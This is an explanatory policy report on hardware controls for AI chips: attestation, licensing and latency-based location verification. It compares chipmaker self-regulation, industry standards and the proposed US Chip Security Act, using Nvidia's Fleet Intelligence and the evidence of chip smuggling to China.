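# Self-regulation, industry standards and government standards for AI chips

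## AI chips, their built-in controls and the kinds of standard

An AI chip is a data-centre processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) or another accelerator, that companies use to train and run large AI models. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in the chip, its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the device) or the server around it that help verify or enforce rules about where the chip is or how its owner uses it. Some already exist because chipmakers and their customers wanted them for commercial security. The US government has since taken an interest in them for its own purposes, which raises the question of whether individual chipmakers, the chipmakers together or the state should specify them.

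Any such rule would apply to very few companies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia leads in chip design, TSMC of Taiwan leads in manufacturing, and ASML of the Netherlands is one of the few suppliers of the machines TSMC needs. It estimates that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would barely affect the rest of the industry. Because the market is so concentrated, one company's private design choice can also determine what most of the market uses.

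### Why governments want controls in the chip

Export enforcement is the most immediate reason. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that nobody has a reliable way of knowing who holds a chip once it has left the exporter. Officials work from a list of barred buyers. A smuggler can set up a new shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to add the old one to the list. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, but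 Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation which found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

Exporters might also benefit. CNAS suggests that the Commerce Department could presume approval for sales to countries such as Vietnam if the chips can verify their approximate location, and presume denial if they cannot.

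Governments also want to check large-scale use. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) points out that regulators have had to trust developers' own figures. A chip that could sign a reading from its own meter would give regulators more reliable figures.

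Developers share the goal of protecting AI models. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, fit in a file that a thief can copy, so developers want chips that keep the weights secret even from people with access to the machine. CNAS notes that these defences overlap heavily with those a government check would need. Customers will therefore pay for some of the engineering whether or not any government asks for it.

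### The mechanisms

Leading chips already ship with secure boot and attestation. Location verification probably needs only new firmware and a network of servers. Licensing and limits on linking chips will take longer, and strong versions of either require new chip hardware.

All of them depend on a root of trust, the small, protected part of a chip that holds its keys. On the H100, the Nvidia data-centre GPU used as the example in most of this literature, the manufacturer fuses keys into the silicon. At start-up, secure boot uses the root of trust to check the manufacturer's cryptographic signature on the firmware, and firmware without a valid signature does not run. Rollback protection stops an owner from going back to an older firmware version with a known security flaw.

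Attestation lets an outsider make this check. The device holds a private key, and the outsider has the matching public key. The device measures itself, for example by recording which firmware it has loaded, and signs the result. The outsider then uses the public key to confirm that the result came from that device and that nobody altered it on the way. The measurement is more trustworthy if it comes from a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of the processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or change. The H100 has one, and Google already uses attestation to check that the chips in its own data centres are sound. Attestation is harder for the largest models, which developers train on thousands of GPUs at once. The H100 can encrypt its traffic with the host computer, but O'Gara and colleagues think that attesting to many GPUs together would probably also require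 encryption hardware on NVLink, the fast connection between them.

Offline licensing makes a chip's performance depend on a digital permit. The issuing body signs the permit, which states how much work the chip may do. The chip verifies the signature and meters its work, and when the allowance runs out, it slows down or stops. The permit contains a device number so that it can't be used on several chips, and a rising serial number so that it can't be used twice. Intel already sells some processor features in roughly this way as Intel On Demand.

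Sources disagree on how soon a governance version could be ready. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) argued that a firmware update could put an early version on exported chips in the short term. Two years later, Ansari still classes hardware off-switches as research and development. The H100 has counters for operations and memory traffic, but Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them, so they are poor evidence against an owner who wants to cheat.

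Limits on linking chips are based on the assumption that frontier training needs very many chips exchanging data at high speed. In the "fixed set" version, chips in a group communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. A more flexible version gives every chip a cryptographic identity and limits how many others it may connect to, with a cap that a regulator could raise or lower. Ansari rates chip-level limits as speculative, the lowest of his four grades. The assumption behind them is also weakening, because start-ups have already pre-trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

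The likely attacker matters as much as the mechanism. Commercial chip security mostly protects the owner from outsiders, but an export control has to withstand attacks by the owner, who may have the chip in a laboratory. Both CNAS papers say that today's features are not designed for a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and firmware alone will not supply tamper-resistant enclosures or keys that nobody can extract. A company can therefore truthfully say that its chips already support attestation even if that attestation is too weak for a government's purpose.

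### How location verification works

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite signals often cannot get through data-centre walls and that an attacker can fake them. The favoured alternative is to time the chip's reply to a server. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and records how long the exchange took.

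Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. If *t* is the round-trip time in milliseconds, the signal spent at most *t*/2 going each way, so the chip lies no farther off than

maximum distance = (*t* / 2) × 200 km.

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip at most 1,000 km from the server. The chip may well be much closer, because congestion, detours in the cable route and the time it takes to compute its signature all lengthen the exchange. A smuggler can deliberately delay a reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away, and a verifier can treat a late reply as a failure to prove location.

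*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses real network timings in a hypothetical example. A Japanese company buys a chip and installs it in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The one-way time is 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip can be at most 933 km from Osaka, just short of the nearest Chinese territory. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the maximum distance to 4,848 km. The longer time doesn't prove that the chip is in China, but it gives an investigator a reason to ask, because China can no longer be ruled out.

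A rule that treats late replies as failures can penalise honest owners. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), which presents a protocol of this kind, notes that internet delays are not directly proportional to physical distance. IAPS found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is some nine times as far away. Under the formula above, 356 milliseconds gives a limit of 35,600 km, which excludes no place on Earth. The remedy is to put landmarks close to the data centres that matter. IAPS at first thought several dozen landmarks would cover the world, but its later estimate, reported by Transformer, is 100 to 500.

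An attacker has two serious ways around the check. One is to use a faster path than fibre, such as a laser link by satellite. A verifier can defeat this by basing the calculation on the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, which no signal can exceed. But then the 10-millisecond reply proves only that the chip is within 1,500 km, and the limit for the chip that really is in Tokyo grows to about 1,400 km, which includes part of north-eastern China. IAPS guesses from some of its own experiments that chips close to a landmark might fail this stricter test more than half the time.

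The other way to fake a chip's location is to extract its private key and load it onto a device at the place where the chip is supposed to be. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each GPU by physical quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key. They report up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

The parts needed for basic location verification exist. Companies already check which country their data is stored in by timing how long replies take, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s, and the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, quotes Nvidia as calling a software version "technically feasible to develop". Whether the method would be reliable across millions of chips is still an open question,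 according to O'Gara and colleagues.

### Kinds of standard

A proprietary design is one that a single company specifies and controls, and it need not work with other companies' products. For example, if one chipmaker's GPUs reported their location in a private format to that company's own servers, a rival's chips could not use the system, and an export agency would have to negotiate with each company separately. Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, is proprietary.

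A voluntary industry standard is a published specification that firms and other parties agree on but that nobody is legally required to follow. The closest example is Caliptra, an open specification for a chip's root of trust. It comes from the Open Compute Project, whose members include almost every large chip and computing firm. According to *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry, 2024), participants in international standards bodies, mostly from industry, debate technical merit until they reach a consensus, and the resulting standard is judged mainly by whether the market adopts it. A standard for location reporting is still at the proposal stage. IETF (2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, offers a common format in which a verifier can record its conclusion about where a device is, but does not cover how the verifier reached that conclusion.

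A government standard is a requirement that a public authority sets or adopts and that is backed by law. FIPS 140-3, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines four increasing levels of security for the modules that hold cryptographic keys. Federal agencies must follow it in their own systems, but private buyers need not. The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, would create a much broader requirement, covering every exported AI chip.

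Who wrote a standard doesn't determine whether it is legally binding. Kerry notes that governments can adopt voluntary standards into law. When a regulation does this by citing the private document, lawyers call it incorporation by reference. A government could make Caliptra compulsory this way without changing its text.

Standards also differ in what they prescribe. A performance standard states the required result and leaves the method open, such as "an exported chip must be able to show that it is outside the restricted countries". A design standard prescribes the method, for example by requiring the chip to have a Caliptra root of trust and answer a challenge from a named set of landmarks every day. A performance standard is often easier for companies with existing products to meet. But if it required the proof to hold up even when the owner tampers with the chip in a laboratory, it would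 rule out most of what is on the market.

### The dispute

People who think self-regulation is enough argue that chipmakers can set and enforce their own rules without legal compulsion. Critics reply that a government may later adopt a standard that differs from the controls each company has already built. Because chips take years to design and stay in service for years, such a mismatch would require changes ranging from new firmware and a second round of testing to redesigning the silicon or retrofitting machines that customers have already installed.

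There are three positions on how to set standards for these controls. The first is that each chipmaker should choose its own approach and the state should not intervene. The second is that the industry should first agree on a shared voluntary standard, which a government could later adopt if it decides it needs a mandate. The third is that the state should set the requirement early, before incompatible designs spread.

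## The case that chipmakers can regulate themselves

A company that designs a processor knows better than any agency which changes to it are safe and which would open a security hole. A chipmaker that learns of a new smuggling method can also change its software or terms of sale straight away, while a bill can stall for months. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would stop Chinese companies from using US AI chips located abroad, but the bill is stuck in the Senate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. On this view, a mandate would add little, because customers already pay for much of the security involved to protect their own models and data. It could also do real damage, because customers might buy elsewhere if they suspected that a government had a way into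 the chip.

Nvidia has made the argument about trust most forcefully. In August 2025, shortly after China's regulator summoned the company over suspected back doors in its chips, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., responded with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported. In it, he attacks proposals for kill switches, which would let somebody disable a GPU remotely without its owner's consent. He argues that a secret entrance meant for one party is a vulnerability that any hacker may find. Nvidia's GPUs run in MRI machines and air-traffic radar as well as in AI data centres, so a stolen switch could do harm outside AI. Good security uses several layers of protection so that no single failure brings down the system, and Reber thinks a kill switch creates a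 single point of failure.

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications, but the government could obtain the keys through an escrow system. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and government access alone made users distrust it. Reber contrasts this with the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which governments and companies worked together to remove. He objects to controls that users cannot refuse, but not to monitoring software that customers choose to install. He also favours independent validation and compliance with global cybersecurity standards.

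The argument is strong against remote shutdown, and it also counts against licensing schemes that would stop a chip when its permit expires. It is much weaker against location checks. Transformer points out that timing a chip's replies requires no kill switch or back door and doesn't expose the data the chip is processing. Clipper's escrow system gave access to the contents of messages, whereas a timed reply reveals only the maximum distance at which the chip could be.

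Reber's insistence on consent is a bigger difficulty, because a smuggler will simply decline to install the software.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia built an anti-smuggling tool along the lines that Reber recommended. It first presented the tool as an opt-in service to help data centres run efficiently. The customer installs a program, called an agent, which sends readings from each server to a dashboard in Nvidia's cloud. The readings cover power use, temperature, how busy the GPUs and their memory are, the condition of the links between them, and errors that may mean a part is about to fail. The agent cannot change any settings, so Nvidia cannot use it to switch off a chip. After cloud companies including Lambda and IREN had tried the service, Nvidia put it on general release as Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia made it free and published the agent's code so that customers could see what it collects.

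Attestation is the part of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence that is useful for export enforcement. An Nvidia server checks each GPU's signed measurements daily, or whenever the customer asks, and returns a pass or a fail. The check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but does not run this check on them.

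How the service establishes location is less clear. An Nvidia official said in late 2025 that the software could estimate a chip's position from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers, TRT World reported, which would be a version of the landmark method. But Nvidia's general-release post describes no such check, and according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, customers assign each machine to a "compute zone", such as a data centre or a country. A dishonest customer could therefore assign a chip to a false location. Nvidia now says that customers can use the tool to verify their chips' location for government audits, so it may since have added the timing check.

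On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory outside the United States for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, would carry out the audits. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the number was growing.

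That is respectable uptake for optional software, but it is a small part of what Nvidia has sold. About a month earlier, a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware, for its article *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, that tens of millions of Nvidia GPUs were in service in approved countries. If the two figures cover the same kinds of GPU, which is uncertain, Fleet Intelligence covers at most about 1% of them. The new rule will raise the share, but it applies only to neoclouds. Server dealers, universities and companies that run their own data centres can still decline the software.

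Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Enforcement matters because the agent reports only from machines on which the customer has installed and enrolled it. A smuggler could enrol the servers that stay in Malaysia and leave out the ones bound for Shanghai, or enrol them all and remove the agent before shipping. To catch this, somebody would have to check the sales records against the list of enrolled machines and investigate any that were never enrolled or had stopped reporting. Nvidia could do this, and could refuse to supply a customer who had no explanation, but it has not publicly committed to either.

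The company also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there. After Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, blocked some inspections, Nvidia's general counsel put it on a no-sale list, according to testimony by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reported in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). This is probably the best evidence that a chipmaker will police its customers. But a visit after delivery can only protect future shipments, and inspectors can be fooled. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other men over an alleged scheme that used substitute servers and swapped identification labels to pass audits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*.

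### The incentive problem

Nvidia earns the same money from a chip whether it stays in Malaysia or moves on to China. If the chip ends up helping a foreign military, the public bears the harm. Economists call this an externality, and it is the standard reason to doubt that sellers will take enough care on their own. Thorough checks also cost money, and one that finds a problem loses the seller a customer.

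Nvidia's defence makes the problem worse. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang says that to his knowledge Nvidia never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or planned to. Even if that is true, a company that answers only for what it believed has little reason to find out more, at least until the authorities treat its ignorance as deliberate. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Nvidia of deliberate ignorance after questioning Huang in private. He later said that Nvidia probably had the controls of a video-game chip company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Huang told senators that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough.

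Defenders of self-regulation can reply that diversion eventually hurts the seller. Nvidia has stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and the credit-rating agency S&P has warned that it may downgrade the company. These losses are serious, but Nvidia stopped the shipments because of new steps by BIS, and S&P's warning cited stricter export controls and the allegations of diversion. The market punished lax controls once officials and journalists had exposed them, and this pressure is a weaker safeguard than a company's own wish to avoid harm.

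Competition also discourages self-regulation. According to Transformer, Nvidia resists tracking because it fears losing overseas customers' trust and market share. A chipmaker that adopted strict controls alone would take that risk while its rivals sold chips without them. Even a company that wanted stronger checks might therefore prefer to wait for a rule that covers everyone.

### How much smuggling there is

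If very few chips are smuggled, the incentive problem matters little in practice, so whether self-regulation has been good enough depends largely on the scale of smuggling. The most careful public estimate is *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It measures smuggled hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025. After allowing for undetected smuggling, *Diversion and resale* gives a median estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all the computing power in China.

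That range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on assumptions, above all about how much smuggling goes undetected and how many of the allegedly diverted chips actually arrived. A later check used customs data instead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, though mismatched customs figures can have other causes.

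In November 2026, SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, gave a higher estimate, that restricted Nvidia hardware in China draws more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Tom's Hardware divided this figure by the rated power of each chip to get 1.5 million B200s at 1,000 watts each, or about 2.1 million H200s at 700 watts each. SemiAnalysis has not published its own chip count, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

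Public records show only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a report by a Washington non-profit that traces illicit networks, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade and company data. It identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*.

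Criminal cases involve far larger sums. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the defendants diverted at least $510 million of them to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. On 1 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of the owner of another company, Earthmade Computer, over servers worth more than $300 million. The department did not name the maker of the GPUs or accuse Nvidia. Taiwanese authorities have accused nine people, linked to companies that include Supermicro and Nvidia, of illegally exporting 130 servers with B300 chips, including 74 servers that reached China. All of these remain allegations.

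Further evidence comes from models that Chinese companies have released openly, which Unemployment Labs, a non-profit research group, examined in November 2026. Before training starts, software fills a model with random numbers, and traces of them survive in the finished weights. The researchers searched for the hardware set-up that would reproduce those traces, and six recent models matched Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. When tested on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, the method was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

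But this doesn't prove smuggling. Fernholz notes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that the developers could have used chips in an offshore data centre, possibly without breaking any law. Such chips would pass a location check no matter who designed it.

Nvidia disputes that the problem is large. In October 2026 Lava, an Israeli security firm, reported 32 restricted B300 chips inside the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. Nvidia's spokesperson replied that diversion in recent court cases came to less than half of one per cent and was a "drop in the bucket" beside China's domestic computing power. But court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have found. The comparison with domestic computing power is also hard to reconcile with Epoch's median estimate, which implies that China smuggled in one unit of computing power for every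 two it obtained legally or made itself. Nvidia may well be right that smugglers take only a small share of its sales, but an export control should be judged by how much smuggled chips add to China's capacity, and on Epoch's figures they add a great deal.

### What prompted the measures of 2026

Nvidia was slow to accept that there was a problem. Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. The same year CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that the data were patchy. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using thousands of smuggled chips. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called such claims "far-fetched", according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China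 Despite US Export Controls*. In its October 2026 statement Nvidia still called smuggling a "nonfactor". On 3 December Huang told the Senate committee he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He said the diversion involved "our customers' customers' customer", far down the supply chain.

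The timing of Nvidia's safeguards suggests that they were a response to government pressure, although Nvidia wrote the software before any law required it, gave it away, and later made it compulsory for a group of customers who might divert chips. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and in July the White House said the government should explore location checks. News of Nvidia's optional tool came in the week that President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China, an announcement that IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) dates to December. The tool then stayed optional for almost a year, through the Supermicro indictment in March 2026, Epoch's estimate in April and the Taiwanese indictments in August.

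Huang resigned in November 2026 after press reports of an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, which was already under investigation for smuggling, and Congress took up the matter. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule against using data centres in third countries to get round the chip restrictions. The next day Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls. According to a chronology by IANS, an Indian news agency, the board reinstated Huang on 23 November and the Fleet Intelligence requirement followed on 30 November. House members questioned Huang the next day, and the Senate hearing came two days later.

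This evidence doesn't prove why Nvidia acted. Part of the delay may have been due to engineering, since a company cannot require a tool it hasn't finished, and the upheaval in Nvidia's leadership could have led to reform even without Congress. Still, Nvidia kept the tool optional for months despite strong evidence of diversion. It made the tool compulsory two weeks after a new federal rule and the day before its chief executive faced questions. The most likely explanation is that the prospect of government action led Nvidia to require the tool, which it had developed partly for commercial reasons.

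Nvidia no longer claims that it can handle the problem alone. In his written testimony, Huang said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together. In the November announcement, the company said it trusted Congress and the administration to set export limits, and it backed legislation to give the remote-access rule firmer legal authority. At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

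Chipmakers' expertise and speed are still good reasons to let them design the mechanisms. They are much weaker reasons to let a chipmaker decide which of its customers must use the mechanisms, or what happens to a customer who refuses, because those decisions can reduce its sales. Nvidia could strengthen its case by publishing its penalties and the results of its checks, and by keeping the requirement in place if Congress loses interest.

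## The case for a government standard

If chipmakers should not decide which customers must accept a location check, or what happens to those who refuse, the law is the obvious alternative. A chipmaker that requires these checks when its rivals do not may lose customers to them, but if the law makes every American seller require the checks, none of them gains by being lax.

Governments also have powers that sellers lack. Nvidia can stop supplying a customer who blocks an inspection, but it cannot fine that customer or look at a rival's sales records. Outsiders have just as little power over Nvidia. Mollman reported that House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. According to KIOS, Mast said afterwards that the most common answers were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". An agency with a legal right to the records would depend much less on a chief executive's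 answers.

Only a government can relax export limits in return for good controls. An industry body can certify that a chip reports its location accurately, but it cannot grant an export licence.

A US law would still leave gaps. It would not bind a Chinese chipmaker selling to a data centre in Malaysia. A location rule also does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips that are legally in an offshore data centre. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a separate rule on such remote access, at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. In an article carried by Business Standard, Eastland describes it as a first step towards keeping Chinese firms off clusters of chips that could train advanced models.

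The government could probably have done more with its existing powers. Exporters need a licence to ship advanced AI chips, and the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), notes that approval is not presumed. Commerce could therefore presumably make a location check a condition of the licence. At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that one of the main questions was "why our government let him do that", referring to Huang's sales, according to Hendrix's transcript. A new statute would help mainly by requiring Commerce to act by a fixed date.

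### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the first version of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), on 8 May 2025. A House version followed a week later, led by the Republican Bill Huizenga and the Democrat Bill Foster. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten text 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. In June Huizenga revised it again and proposed adding it to the House's annual defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

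In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post that quotes the committee text at length, Rehman (2026) found that the committee text had longer deadlines than the original bill and that some of its duties were weaker. The June amendment loosened the requirements further.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House committee text, March 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
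| Methods that satisfy it | Location verification | Audits, company attestations, location checks or others | The same |
| Limit on what Commerce may demand | Techniques feasible and appropriate at enactment | The same, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, so far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
| Reports of possible diversion to Commerce | Compulsory | Compulsory | At Commerce's discretion |
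| First study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| If Commerce finds further mechanisms appropriate | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |

The June amendment covers chips and computers in a few categories of the US export-control list, along with functionally equivalent products. It excludes ordinary central processors, chips that route network traffic, and anything that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres. The 2025 bill had none of these exclusions. Companies that only manufacture other firms' designs, such as TSMC, would not have to comply.

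The requirement applies when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it to another country or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips in the United States are exempt. On a literal reading, chips already installed abroad are also exempt, as long as nobody moves them or passes them to a new user. The first rule would therefore not force owners to retrofit every machine sold before it took effect, although it could apply to older machines when they change hands.

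#### The permitted mechanisms

A covered chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that makes it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern". That means any country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, and any other country that Commerce adds. The amendment lists several kinds of mechanism:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
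- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-based company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable;
- location verification by timing a chip's replies to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that the chip has not been diverted.

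"Attestation" here means a company's formal statement about its stock of chips, which need not involve cryptographic attestation by the chips themselves. A US company that makes such a statement must also certify that it has continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The option seems to suit American cloud companies that run their own data centres abroad, since they never hand the chips to anyone else.

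The menu of options makes the bill weaker than some of its supporters suggest. *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, describes it as requiring manufacturers to adopt technical security measures. The House committee on China said the bill would make Commerce implement location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Cotton's original bill would have done that, but under the later texts Commerce could accept a periodic inventory with no technical feature in the chip.

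The allegations of substitute servers and swapped labels in the Supermicro case suggest that smugglers already know how to beat the audit option. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. An operator that knows when the auditors are coming can move or borrow machines beforehand. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits as well as scheduled ones for a similar reason. Commerce could solve this by requiring short-notice audits, but the amendment does not oblige it to.

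#### The deadlines

Commerce would start assessing possible mechanisms on the day the bill became law. It would have 210 days to tell Congress which ones it planned to propose, 270 days to publish draft regulations and a year to issue the final rule. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the industry would see Commerce's preferred mechanisms by late July 2027, the draft by late September and the final rule by the end of that year.

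The first rule can call only for "techniques that are feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. This is probably the most valuable phrase in the bill for a chipmaker, because Commerce could not use the first rule to demand a tamper-proof chip that engineers hoped to finish in 2029. Basic location checks would probably qualify, since they need only firmware and servers that companies can build now. But the amendment does not define "feasible", and Commerce would make the first judgement. The phrase could also conflict with the demand for "reliable verification". If the techniques available in December 2026 prove unreliable against an owner with a laboratory, Commerce will have to decide which requirement to relax.

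In a second stage, Commerce would study stronger mechanisms, including ways to stop owners from tampering with chips, within two years of enactment and every year for three years after that. It would have to estimate what each method would cost, how it would affect performance, whether it would create new vulnerabilities and how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat it at scale. Commerce could then require the mechanisms it thought appropriate within two years of completing a study.

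In Rehman's worst case, the improved mechanisms would arrive about four years after enactment, around the end of 2030. But if each annual study starts its own two-year period, which is the natural reading, a study finished at the end of 2031 could lead to a requirement at the end of 2033. Chipmakers would have to design several generations of products before they knew whether Commerce would use this power.

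The second stage of Cotton's 2025 bill would have required Commerce to study "workload verification" (checks on what a chip is computing) and ways to change how an illegally acquired chip functions. The June amendment drops both topics. It also directs Commerce to develop incentives for any useful mechanism it finds and leaves requirements optional, whereas Cotton's bill directed Commerce to develop requirements.

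#### Reporting and inspection

The bill's inspection powers have grown while its other duties have weakened. Commerce could verify the ownership and location of exported chips and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. Under the 2025 text, it could demand the information it needs only from holders of an export licence or other authorisation. The June version extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. A violation would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, the main US export-control statute, and carry the same penalties.

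The conditions for reporting have also changed. Under the 2025 bill, a licence holder had to report credible information that a chip had been moved, changed hands or been tampered with. The March text instead required a report if, after a reasonable time for checking or repair, a mechanism still could not confirm that a chip had not been diverted. This is better against smugglers, because a chip becomes suspicious when it stops responding. But a congested network can also make a location check fail, so the length of the repair period would matter a great deal to honest owners. Under the June amendment, the final rule "may" include such reporting, so Commerce could leave it out.

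### How far a chipmaker could predict the rule

Chipmakers can already guess that the first requirement would cover data-centre chips sent abroad, and that a software or firmware location check would probably be among the accepted methods. These parts of the bill have been fairly stable. A U.S. House of Representatives draft from July 2025 already listed audits and company certifications, and the House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, a discussion draft from that August, gave Commerce a year.

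Under the bill, Commerce would choose which mechanisms are acceptable and could set different ones for different regions and companies, so the same GPU might need a timed location check in Malaysia but only an annual audit in Britain. The bill leaves out details that an engineer needs, such as how often a chip must reply, who runs the landmark servers, how precise the result must be and whether competing companies must use the same message format. It is mostly a performance standard, but Commerce could turn it into a design standard when it writes the rule.

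Suppose a company ships a GPU in 2027 whose firmware sends signed, timed replies to the company's own servers. Commerce might accept the system as it is, or it might require independent landmarks and a common format, which new firmware could probably provide. In the second stage, it might require keys that withstand laboratory attacks. A software update could not meet that requirement on a chip without suitable hardware.

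The amendment's limits on hardware changes and kill switches offer less protection than they appear to. Under the bill's rules of construction, nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence that disables a chip outside an approved area, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. That is weaker than banning Commerce from requiring them, and the same clause leaves its other export-control powers intact. The limit on hardware changes also applies only to location verification, so it does not cover a tamper-resistant enclosure or better-protected keys.

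Commerce could also waive the requirements, but only if it found that the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers have not dealt with the volume of foreign chips outside the rule. It would then have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. These conditions look hard to meet together, but a future administration that disliked the rule could still weaken it by choosing the mildest mechanisms.

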